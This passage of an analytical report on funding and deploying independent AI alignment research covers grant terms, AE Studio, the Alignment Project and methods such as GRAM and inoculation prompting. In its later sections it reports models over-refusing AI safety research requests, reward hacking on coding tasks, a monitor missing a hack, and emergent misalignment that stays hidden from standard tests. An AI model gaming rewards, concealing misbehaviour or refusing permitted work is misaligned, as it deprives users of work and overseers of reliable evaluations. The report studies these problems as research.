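or about $480,000. The two ends of the advertised range give $410,000 and $546,000. The 30% is an assumption and may be too low, since it has to cover payroll taxes and health insurance as well as the office and the accounts. Each extra month costs about $80,000.

Computing costs come on top of staff costs and vary widely. The main self-other overlap experiment took about an hour on one rented chip. The largest model that Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion parameters. Training a model of that size takes roughly 2,100 hours on an H100, a common training chip, if it uses the usual 20 tokens per parameter and the chip runs at 40% of its top speed. At an assumed $3 an hour, one run costs about $6,000. A team could easily need twenty such runs to find good settings and compare methods, which would add about a quarter to the staff cost.

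Few grants to individual projects are this large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offered up to £200,000 per project through its Challenge Fund, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 grants recommended to the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The median was about $240,000, and only 25 reached $480,000. Many of these were for an organisation's general costs, so they had to pay for more than one project.

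| Source | Size of award | Share of the $480,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| AISI Challenge Fund | At most £200,000 (about $270,000) | At most 56% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Median of about $240,000 | 50% |
| The Alignment Project, first round | Average of about £450,000 (about $600,000) | 126% |

Of these three, only the Alignment Project, a fund led by AISI, would normally cover the whole budget. A team with a smaller grant would have to find a second funder, use fewer engineers or finish in three months.

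### Consulting profits

A company that spends its own profits doesn't have to convince a funder that an idea is worth trying. AE Studio originally planned to fund research this way. In 2023 it had about 150 staff, gave 5% of its revenue to charity and intended to start companies, sell them and put the proceeds into research. In *AE and AI Alignment*, the company argues that it has no financial reason to speed up AGI and can explore areas that attract little research funding.

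Graziano's project shows the advantage of funding research from company profits. Few review panels would have kept paying while the engineers repeatedly failed to produce a theory of consciousness. But profits can disappear in a bad year, and no outsider checks whether the company has chosen its projects well.

AE Studio has since moved away from this arrangement. In 2025 it called its research "self-funded and independent", but by late 2026 its *We do alignment work on neglected approaches* described the team as "Independent and grant-funded". Even the 2025 description was incomplete. In its post introducing self-other overlap, AE Studio credits a grant programme run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, "with additional support from AE Studio". That wording suggests the grant was the main source of funding, which is hard to reconcile with Rosenblatt's 2024 statement that the alignment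 work had taken no external funding. The grant may have gone to a researcher rather than the company.

### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, the official notice for *The Alignment Project* announced a £15 million fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. Awards would usually be between £50,000 and £1 million, and Amazon Web Services would provide computing. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* named the first 60 winners and put the total at £27 million. More than 800 applicants competed, and about one in thirteen won. AISI helped the 101 applicants it shortlisted to improve their plans and budgets, and more than half of them won.

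UK AISI said in February that the next funding round would open in the summer, but it didn't. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A single round can pay for a prototype, but an organisation can't rely on it to fund permanent staff.

The terms favour established teams. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that funders pay monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. On the example budget, a team would spend about $80,000 before the first payment arrived, and more if the funder took a few weeks to process the report. A university or profitable consultancy can manage this, but a new nonprofit may not have the cash. AISI may make one advance payment, only in exceptional cases.

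The fund covers all eligible costs, including salaries and overheads that directly support the project. It doesn't cover training, because AISI expects teams to have the necessary skills already, so a consultancy that wants to teach good engineers about alignment has to pay for that itself. AISI allows time for recruitment but prefers projects to start soon after both sides sign, which suits an employer that already has engineers on staff.

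An originator can take part without leaving their job, but the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the organisation that receives the grant (the host). If the host is the building team's employer, it can pay the originator as a consultant. The host then answers to the funders for everything the originator does. An independent researcher can also apply, and AISI may find a host to handle the money.

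Winners also get advice from an AISI researcher, usually in monthly calls. This could help engineers who see the originator only once a week. It could also steer an unusual project towards AISI's existing interests, especially since the same adviser helps write the proposal.

### One donor or several

Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded to all its winners combined. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The base includes a small budget for funding other alignment researchers and shared services that Resolution relies on.

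A large grant from one donor saves a lot of fundraising. Resolution can pay well above the usual level at nonprofits and universities, and its directors can plan further ahead than a six-month grant would allow. But the grant's conditions encourage growth, so a laboratory that should stay at 40 people while its ideas mature has a financial reason to recruit more. Hiring is much easier to measure than progress on a proof, and the published terms don't mention research results. That omission is probably sensible for theory, where a good two-year target would be hard to write.

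An organisation that depends on one donor would also find it hard to survive a disagreement with that donor. Resolution wants to raise money from several sources once it has shown that AI can help with its research. It expects much more philanthropic money to become available, some from the OpenAI Foundation and some as a result of Anthropic going public. Some of the new donors would owe their wealth to companies whose plans Resolution may need to criticise.

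*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports commitments to the nonprofit from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs, supports the AI Safety Fund.

FAR.AI doesn't say how much each funder gives, so the number of funders can be misleading about how much it depends on any one of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, about 3% of the $30 million. If Coefficient Giving provides most of the rest, FAR.AI and Resolution depend on the same donor to a similar degree.

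Most of that $919,000 was also conditional. The fund offered $719,000 as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. If the match is one to one, FAR.AI would have to raise $719,000 from other donors to collect it all. The fund hopes that such pledges will make organisations less dependent on it, and it evaluated applicants more favourably if they accepted them. A well-known organisation can probably find matching donors, but someone with an unusual idea and few contacts will find it harder and may spend months raising money instead of testing the idea.

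### Defence agencies

US defence and intelligence agencies pay for some research close to alignment, often at universities. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), an interpretability paper, lists DARPA and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, as partly funding the work of one scientist, Xiang Ren. The IARPA contract is part of HIATUS, a programme on identifying who wrote a text. A researcher can apparently combine such money with other grants and work on a related question, though the acknowledgement doesn't specify how much of the agencies' money went into this paper.

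AE Studio is trying to win government work of its own. It displays "Awardable" badges from three US procurement marketplaces, including one for GRAM. The badges mean officials have judged a proposal suitable for an agency to buy, but they are not contracts and bring in no money.

Even so, the hope of winning government customers has changed how AE Studio presents its research. It now calls alignment "a national asset" that makes AI reliable under pressure. This is partly true, because a military user would certainly want a model that follows instructions. But a defence customer will usually want a method that works on its own systems by a set date. Engineers could spend most of a defence contract fitting the method to one customer's software and learn little about whether the idea behind it is right.

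### Frontier labs and investors

Frontier labs can offer computing and model access as well as money. Anthropic has supported AE Studio's work with computing and, through the AI Alignment Foundation, money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI says it wants to support conceptual and speculative research that may not fit any one company's plans. Several of the first projects seem to fit that description. For example, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how a system's ability to remember or forget could shape its behaviour.

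Donated computing is more likely to encourage work that resembles the lab's own. A lab is unlikely to train a model with an architecture it doesn't intend to use, and a team that needs the lab's chips will tend to propose something the lab might adopt. This can help a good method reach production, but the most neglected ideas will need support from other sources.

Investors pay for research in exchange for a stake in the business and a share of any profits. In *there should be more alignment driven startups*, AE Studio argues that existing organisations may hesitate to spend heavily on speculative experiments, while investors might accept the risk for a large reward if one succeeds. AE Studio had already announced plans in 2023 for a network of investors, a competition with $50,000 in seed funding, and companies it would start itself. The Alignment Project also puts companies in touch with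 venture capital funds.

Like any start-up, this model works only if somebody eventually buys the result, and investors may want to keep the details secret. AE Studio itself worried about "safety-washing", in which a company presents ordinary products as a contribution to safety, and about starting races between companies. It said that for-profit safety work would have to be technically rigorous, but didn't say who would check.

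### Who pays when the idea fails?

The type of agreement matters as much as the source of the money. A grant pays for a good-faith effort to answer a question, and the funder accepts that the result may be negative. Under a fixed-price contract, the team promises a specific deliverable for an agreed sum and covers any extra cost itself. If the example project took eight months instead of six, the team would lose about $160,000.

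A fixed-price team that promises a working prototype and a report on the tests gives the funder what it paid for even if the tests fail. If the team instead promises a method that works, it also bears the risk that the idea is wrong, because it is paid nothing for a failure. With a 10% chance of success, that team would need to charge about $4.8 million to break even on average, because it would be paid for only one project in ten. A team that accepted less would have a strong reason to choose a test it was sure to pass.

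A milestone contract divides the payment into stages. For example, the funder might pay $120,000 for each of four stages, and the prototype might fail its main test in the third. If the funder pays only for positive results, the team has spent $360,000 and received $240,000. If the funder pays for any completed test, the team recovers its costs and the funder keeps the last $120,000. The second version is much better for alignment research, where a reliable negative result is worth paying for.

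| Agreement | Who pays if the idea is wrong | Who pays for delays | Main temptation for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | The team, unless the funder adds money | Carrying on after the answer is clear |
| Fixed price for a prototype and test report | The funder | The team | Building something crude |
| Fixed price for a method that works | The team | The team | Choosing an easy test |
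| Milestones that require positive results | The funder for earlier stages, the team for the failed one | The team | Changing the test or rerunning it |
| Milestones that require completed tests | The funder | The team | Rushing the tests |

The Alignment Project awards grants to nonprofits and universities, but pays them much as it would under a milestone contract. UK AISI accepts papers, code, experiments or prototypes as results, and asks for a final report. Its guidance doesn't require a positive finding. If a team can't finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back unless the team has valid reasons. They may provide extra funding, but don't guarantee it. The funders therefore take on most of the risk that an idea is wrong, but leave the team with most of the risk that the work takes too long.

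A team that plans to stop early should check this rule before it signs. Dropping a hopeless idea after two months is good research management, but it could look like failing to finish the project. The safest approach is to define the early test as a deliverable, so a team that stops after a clear failure has still done what it promised.

### Client work competes for the same engineers

A consultancy profits when a client pays more for an engineer's time than the engineer costs. A grant that only reimburses costs leaves no profit. The company therefore has a financial reason to move its best people off the alignment project when an important client needs urgent help. In a quiet year, it has an incentive to put idle engineers on a grant whether or not they suit the work.

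AE Studio has reduced the problem by hiring people specifically for alignment, but it doesn't say publicly who decides when a client and an originator want the same person. A funder could name the key engineers in the agreement, set a minimum share of their time and require the company to get its consent before replacing them. The Alignment Project has a weaker safeguard. It pays only for staff who work directly on the funded project and whose time has a full audit trail. The records would show whether a company had charged the grant for client work, but they wouldn't stop the company from replacing an excellent engineer with an average one.

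### A charity that buys from its founder

Having a charity pay for AE Studio's work, as the AI Alignment Foundation did with GRAM, has advantages. Donors can give to a charity without enriching a company's owners. AISI's fund offers nonprofits grants, but a company may have to give up a share of its ownership. Under UK subsidy rules, a business may also be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three years. The example project costs about £357,000, so one grant of that size could use up the whole allowance.

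The foundation risks paying AE Studio too much, or continuing to hire it when another team would do better work. All four of the foundation's active projects are lines of research that AE Studio already pursued. The company may well be the best choice for this work, since it knows the methods, but donors can't tell whether the foundation considered other teams.

US law lets a charity buy from a company that one of its leaders controls, provided it doesn't pay more than the services are worth. If it pays more, the person who benefits owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and 200% if they fail to put it right. A board can protect itself by having members with no stake in the deal approve it, comparing prices elsewhere and recording its reasons at the time. Charities must also report transactions with officers, their families and companies they control on a form called Schedule L, according to ProPublica's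 *For A Loving Future*, a page about an unrelated charity.

The public filings closest to this case are not very informative. Siviq's *Flourishing Future Foundation* reproduces the 2024 tax return of a charity that Rosenblatt chairs. The charity had no income that year, spent $1,971 and ended with about $58,000. It reported no loans to officers and no transactions that gave insiders an excessive benefit, but it filed the short return for small charities, which doesn't require a list of ordinary purchases from insiders' companies.

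In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $300,000 for the same charity, $270,000 of it as a matching pledge, but listed the recipient's legal name as the Agentic Future Foundation. Neither document shows whether this is an earlier name for the AI Alignment Foundation or a separate body. Either way, a charity that takes in $200,000 or more in a year has to file the full return, so later filings should show how much money went to AE Studio, if it was enough to report. The foundation could answer the question sooner by publishing its contracts with the company, the rates it pays and the names of the board members who approved them.

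### A lab that funds research on its own models

A frontier lab benefits when research makes its models look safe or supports the methods it already uses. It can influence research without interfering with the results, by choosing the topics, refusing access to a model, or not renewing a grant after an unfavourable paper.

The Alignment Project has the best-documented safeguards. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the selection process, and the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer it. OpenAI also joined after experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals, so applicants could hardly have tailored their proposals to please OpenAI. That protection would be weaker in a second round, because applicants would know OpenAI was a funder. AISI checks its reviewers for conflicts of interest, and the advisers who help applicants don't sit on the panel that assesses them. Anthropic,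 Microsoft and several public bodies contribute to the same fund, so any one company would find it harder to steer.

The right to publish is less secure. UK AISI says any restrictions will depend on the project and its funding source, and that investors may be concerned about commercially sensitive information. It advises applicants to ask in advance, but says the funding agreement is typically not negotiable. A clear promise that no funder can block a negative result would be better.

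GRAM had no such separation, since Anthropic employed two of the authors and helped pay for the work. The connections are at least public, and both sides were open about the method's limits. But this was an easy case for Anthropic, because the team trained its own small models and had nothing embarrassing to report about Claude. It would be harder if an outside team depended on a lab's computing power and found a serious flaw in that lab's production model. Before starting, such a team should have a written right to publish after a fixed delay for security fixes, and enough money from elsewhere to finish the work if the lab withdraws.

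## What happens to a prototype afterwards, and can it do harm?

A working prototype shows that a method can do roughly what its originator claimed. Before a frontier lab puts the method into a production model, its engineers also have to find out what else the method changes. A method can easily fail at this stage even if the idea behind it is right.

### Research and production are different jobs

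In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed hiring managers and research leads, who described safety research and production implementation as distinct roles at frontier labs. Researchers test new ideas, and implementers fit those ideas into a production system, where a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. On their careers pages, the labs play down a different division, the one between researchers and engineers. An engineer at a lab can work entirely on research, with no part in building the next production model.

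Anthropic gives an example of a side effect in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company found that a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced the problem to an imbalance between datasets meant to make the model safer as an agent. The imbalance had taught the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style, though each dataset may well have looked fine by itself.

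MATS concludes that nobody can study this kind of work outside the frontier labs. The work requires senior software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop, and the labs mostly fill the posts with engineers who already know their systems. A team building prototypes outside the labs therefore has little chance to learn what implementers need.

MATS's conclusion is slightly too strong, because outsiders can test small models for some side effects. When readers worried that inoculation prompting might teach models to ignore instructions, Nevan Wichers ran a standard test of instruction following. He reported in the discussion thread *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?* that using the method on data with no bad behaviour to inoculate against had harmed instruction following on one dataset but not on another.

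But he could hardly have found a problem that Anthropic discovered in its own training. When the company tested its monitoring software on realistic examples of reward hacking, the software missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permissible. Only someone with access to both the software and the prompt could have noticed that one safety measure had weakened the other.

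Some of the organisations MATS interviewed suggested letting fellows practise submitting changes to large shared codebases and working with other people's code. This might help fellows write prototypes that implementers could take over more easily, though it wouldn't expose them to a lab's training pipeline.

### How inoculation prompting reached production

Inoculation prompting is the best-documented method from fellows and outside researchers that a frontier lab says it uses in production. However, Anthropic was using it before these researchers published it. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic cites both October 2025 papers and says it has used the method on a significant part of its coding environments since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025.

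So Anthropic didn't get the method from the finished papers, although the order of publication suggests it did. The idea may have started with Anthropic's staff, with fellows who shared early results, or with both. The papers' main contribution was to test the method in public and show other developers when it works. There is still no clear public example of a frontier lab using an outside engineering team's finished prototype in a product.

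This method was convenient to adopt. Anthropic calls it "a simple adjustment to RL [reinforcement learning] prompts". The lab can leave the model's architecture and the reward alone, use the new prompts only where cheating is common, and drop them from the next training run if they cause trouble. Wichers and colleagues also suggested choosing the prompt that makes the model misbehave most before any training. That is only a noisy predictor of how well a prompt will work, but testing a prompt this way takes very little compute.

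The method requires the developer to know in advance which bad behaviour to expect. This wasn't much of an obstacle for Anthropic, which had tracked reward hacking through several generations of models. Its production data is messier than most experimental data, and the two research groups disagreed about whether one general prompt works when only half the examples are bad. A lab can settle that question by testing such a prompt on its own data.

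Reward hacking continued after Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting, which it mainly uses to stop cheating learned in training from turning into other kinds of bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1, a later model, cheated on 14% of a set of coding problems chosen to elicit cheating. Opus 4.5 cheated on none of those problems but on 55% of a set of impossible tasks when it had no instruction against cheating.

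GRAM asks much more of a developer:

| | Inoculation prompting | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Some of the training prompts | Extra neurons in every layer, and rules for which parameters learn from each text |
| When the lab has to decide | Before a round of reinforcement learning | Before it trains the model from scratch |
| What the lab has to identify | Tasks on which the model is likely to cheat | Text on each dangerous subject, across the training data |
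| If the method harms the model | Repeat some of the later training | Probably train a new model |

GRAM is most useful to a company that wants several versions of one model. According to Anthropic, one training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations. A company that wanted only one version could filter its data instead. Anthropic also notes that the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Implementers would want to see a GRAM model do the jobs customers pay for, and only a lab could afford to test that at full scale.

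### Where else can a prototype go?

Publishing the code is the simplest option. AE Studio has done this for GRAM, so other researchers can now check the results or adapt the method. But code for a paper usually stops working after a few years unless someone updates it, and AE Studio doesn't say in its announcements who will maintain GRAM's. Maintenance matters little for code that only has to support a paper, but a funder who wants other teams to rely on a tool, such as the verification toolkit ARIA is paying for, should pay for maintenance too. One engineer working one day a week, at a salary of $210,000 plus 30% for overheads, would cost about $55,000 a year.

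A government agency might buy a prototype. AE Studio has an "awardable" listing for GRAM in a marketplace run by the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The listing makes a sale possible, but it doesn't mean any agency has deployed GRAM or tested it on a frontier model. An agency that buys finished models from a frontier lab couldn't add GRAM to them, so it would have to pay for a new model or persuade the lab to train one.

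Starting a company is another possibility. Three weeks after the announcement, AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* quoted *Fortune*'s suggestion that labs could sell one model with different capabilities unlocked for different customers. That would be a good business for a lab, but a start-up would first need its own model or a lab as a customer. AE Studio doesn't appear to have founded a company around either GRAM or self-other overlap.

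Most prototypes probably end without an announcement when the team moves on, but sometimes a team says that a method needs more work. In a comment on *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, a researcher working with the alignment group Geodesic described a method related to inoculation prompting, meant to explain away misaligned behaviour during training. The results were modestly positive, but the team thought the method was "not production-ready yet". Saying so publicly is useful because labs learn not to rely on the method, and other researchers learn that it still needs improvement.

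### The case for a negative alignment tax

If adoption depends so much on convenience, researchers could look for methods that developers would want even if they didn't care about safety. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, defines the tax as the extra burden of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, such as more developer time, more computing or lost performance. In the entry's best case, the tax is zero.

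AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that the alignment tax could be negative, meaning that an alignment method could also make a model more capable. Companies are determined to build more capable AI, so any company that refused to use such a method would fall behind. Getting companies to adopt it would not require a law or a moral appeal to their chief executives. AE Studio has since added that future models may keep learning after release, and that further improvement is less likely to remove an alignment property if that property also makes the model more capable.

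AE Studio's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF made models less toxic and much more useful, and the leading labs all adopted it. AE Studio also mentions rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning, and credits this for the improved safety of OpenAI's o1. A commenter replied that OpenAI hadn't confirmed using the method for o1.

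Several commenters objected to how AE Studio counted the benefits of RLHF, because a developer could use the same technique to train a model to be helpful without training it to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 40 for usefulness before RLHF, 80 after training for helpfulness alone, and 78 after training for both helpfulness and safety. RLHF nearly doubled the score, but including safety training lowered it by two points. The definition compares the aligned system with an unaligned alternative, and the fair alternative here is the model that scores 80.

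AE Studio accepted that a technique can improve both safety and capability, but said it was looking for a method whose two benefits are also hard to separate. For example, if a model reasoned better because it took other people's interests into account, a developer couldn't keep the better reasoning and drop the concern for others. This would be an excellent property, but AE Studio's best-known prototypes don't have it. Self-other overlap slightly lowered the general scores of two of the three models, and GRAM reduces training costs without making a model more capable.

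Inoculation prompting doesn't need a negative tax either. In most of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, it had little effect on the abilities they wanted to keep. Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to care about reward hacking, since customers don't want code that only passes the tests. For many methods, a low tax and a problem the lab already wants to fix may be enough.

### Does this work speed up AI?

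A method that makes models more capable could also bring dangerous AI closer. AE Studio answered this objection in 2023 by arguing that its accidental contribution to capabilities would be negligible, given how hard everyone else was already working to advance them. It still promised to be careful about what it shared and expected the benefits of its work to outweigh the harm.

This is a reasonable reply for a small team whose experiments mostly don't work, and it fits the record so far, since neither GRAM nor self-other overlap has produced a capability gain worth worrying about. But it doesn't fit the argument for a negative alignment tax, because companies will feel obliged to adopt a method only if it gives them a noticeable advantage. If AE Studio develops such a method and every leading company adopts it, the effect on capabilities won't be negligible.

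Team size is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. RLHF, AE Studio's own example, owes a good deal to alignment researchers. Resolution credits Geoffrey Irving with an important early role in establishing it at OpenAI and DeepMind. RLHF later made chatbots much more useful and commercially valuable. It is hard to say whether this has made the world safer, but a few people's alignment research clearly affected the whole industry.

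A better test is to compare how much a method improves safety with how much sooner it brings dangerous AI. Suppose a method gives every lab a gain equal to one month of normal progress, so that dangerous AI arrives up to a month sooner. If an extra month of preparation would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the method has to reduce that risk by more than 0.1 points to be worth releasing. The amount of other capabilities research matters mainly because someone else might have found the same improvement soon anyway, in which case the method brings AI forward by less than a month and is easier to justify. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a team making this comparison at least has to estimate the safety benefit, which AE Studio's reply doesn't require.

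The company also cites its 2024 survey of alignment researchers. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities. As a commenter pointed out, "some probability" could be tiny. A researcher could disagree with the statement and still object to a method designed to make models more capable.

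In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, AE Studio tells policymakers that alignment research is probably key to keeping a competitive edge. This may be a good way to get safety funding from people who fear regulation. But a government that pays for alignment to win a race will want methods that help it go faster, and may lose interest in one that makes a model safer but slightly less capable.

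### What should a team check before publishing?

Some alignment research is dual-use, meaning people can use it for harm as well as good. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, "subject to dual-use review", but it didn't explain in its launch announcement who will do the review or what would make them hold a paper back. AE Studio let entrants to its 2023 ideas contest mark an idea as dangerous to spread. This is sensible, although the person who came up with an idea may be slower than others to notice the danger.

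Reviewers should first ask what a reader could do with the paper that they couldn't do before. For most prototypes, the answer will be little that is dangerous. An account of how GRAM separates virology from other subjects, for example, doesn't teach anyone virology. Releasing a trained model with its virology module still attached would be riskier, especially if the model were much larger than the ones in the experiments. The team could publish the method and the code, but release only models without the dangerous modules.

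Methods that improve capabilities need a closer look, because the capability gain that makes a lab want the method is also the reason for concern. The team could show the work to a few labs' safety staff before publishing, but this would give those labs an advantage and leave other safety researchers unable to check it. Publishing the safety results first and the most efficient implementation later might be a better compromise, although a capable reader may be able to work out the implementation from the results.

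When several organisations share a project, they should agree before the work starts on who will review the paper and how long the review can take. By the time the paper is ready, the originator, the engineers, the funder and perhaps a lab will all have seen the results, and each may have different rules. They should also choose at least one reviewer who won't be an author. A deadline of, say, 30 days would make it harder for anyone to use safety as an excuse to bury an embarrassing result, and the reviewers could ask for more time if they gave a specific reason.

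### When a method works only in the demonstration

A method that appears to work can do harm if developers rely on it and relax other precautions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found this risk in three common remedies for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

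One remedy is to mix the bad data with good data, but the model can still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 25% when they asked for answers in the form of Python code, which resembled the training data.

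Training the models on good data afterwards didn't reliably solve the problem either. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt hinted at code.

Inoculation prompting, the third remedy, had the same weakness. Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt in form could bring the bad behaviour back, even if they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2025. They inoculated a model against insecure code by telling it during training that it was evil, and later found that the instruction "You write secure code" brought out some of the misbehaviour.

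This is less alarming for Anthropic's models than it sounds, because the company uses the method in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues couldn't reproduce that training, but when they made their experiments more like it, by using the model's own answers or adding reasoning, they generally found less hidden misbehaviour, though some remained. They say all three remedies may still be worth using, as long as developers know that a clean result on standard tests doesn't rule out the problem.

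A reader of the original papers had similarly worried that inoculation could make developers more confident in a model without removing its best-hidden misbehaviour. One of the researchers agreed that this seemed true, but said most other methods of overseeing AI have the same weakness. He expected inoculation to help as one of several defences, but not to be fully reliable alone. Implementers can plan around this limit if the team reports it along with the good results.

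Outside teams could copy the procedure Anthropic uses for its own fixes. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, the company builds a simple test that reproduces it and uses that test to develop a fix. It trains on data that resembles neither the test nor the monitoring and audits, and it doesn't use the monitoring and audits to develop the fix, so they can still show whether the fix worked. The findings on conditional misalignment suggest that a small team's final test should include both prompts that look like the training data and prompts that look nothing like it.

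Publicity can create false reassurance even when the paper is careful. According to AE Studio's newsletter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models (models anyone can download and modify) safer. Judd Rosenblatt went further in *The Wall Street Journal*, proposing a plan centred on GRAM for America to build the world's most capable open-weight model with its dangerous abilities removed. He wrote that a GRAM model had behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous information, even after attackers tried to put it back.

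That is a fair summary of some small experiments, but the attackers in them had little data and the largest model had 5 billion parameters. Someone who downloads a frontier model could spend far more on retraining it, and the developer can't recall it if the protection fails. A mistaken claim about an open-weight model could therefore do more harm than one about a model that stays on a company's servers, where the company can quickly add another safeguard.

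### Taking senior researchers from other groups

Even a successful project can harm the field by employing people another project needed more. Resolution has acknowledged this risk in its own hiring. The same risk applies to any new laboratory, and to AE Studio if it hired established researchers to direct its engineers.

The loss is larger than one person's work. Suppose a researcher who supervises four juniors at a small nonprofit moves to a large laboratory, where good managers and engineers free them to supervise six. The field has gained room for two more juniors, but the original four have lost their supervisor. Some may struggle to find another place, since few organisations have supervisors to spare. The move could still be worthwhile if the nonprofit replaces the researcher quickly.

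Resolution has reason to care about this even if it needs few junior staff itself. It expects new ideas to become more valuable as AI takes over routine research, and says that healthy fields produce them through contact between generations of scientists. It has asked for suggestions on how to create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas, and hopes to work closely with organisations that focus on training. These intentions are good, but they depend on other groups keeping enough senior staff to do the training.

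A researcher's move to a lab can also help a method spread, as it did when Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler took gradient routing to Anthropic. If implementation depends on knowing a lab's systems, hiring the originator may be one of the more reliable ways to get an outside idea taken seriously. But the old team loses the person who understood the idea best. The new employer could let the recruit spend a day a week on the old project for the first six months. This would take about 26 working days and give the old team time to finish the prototype or find someone else to lead it.

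## Do AI research agents replace the hired engineers?

AE Studio gives an originator a team that writes code and runs experiments. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a code editor, can now do much of this work for a few dollars an hour. If originators can direct these agents without help, AE Studio's main service may lose its value, and originators may have one less reason to join a large laboratory. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award because it expected something similar.

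### How much engineering can agents do?

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested at coding and optimisation, which are a good part of a building team's work.

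An originator would work with the agents, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot of this kind of work. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model cut the time needed by nearly half. However, the pilot covered only one task, and success on it was easy to measure by timing the program.

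The effect inside a frontier lab may already be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

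### Nine agents and one alignment problem

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which AI agents did alignment research from the first idea to the final test. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

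The strong model had four billion parameters and its teacher half a billion. In the main test, they had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers scored each training method by how much of the gap between the two models it recovered:

gap recovered = (trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if trained on correct answers, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

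Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate computing environments. They shared their findings on a forum, exchanged code, and sent predictions to a remote server that returned a score. Each copy started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some of the data more weight, and then chose its own experiments.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in total. The human attempt probably cost nearly as much, since two people working eight-hour days for a week would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate that Chen and colleagues pay their researchers. The agents therefore achieved much more for similar money, but the comparison is uneven because the people were tuning old methods while the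 agents could invent new ones.

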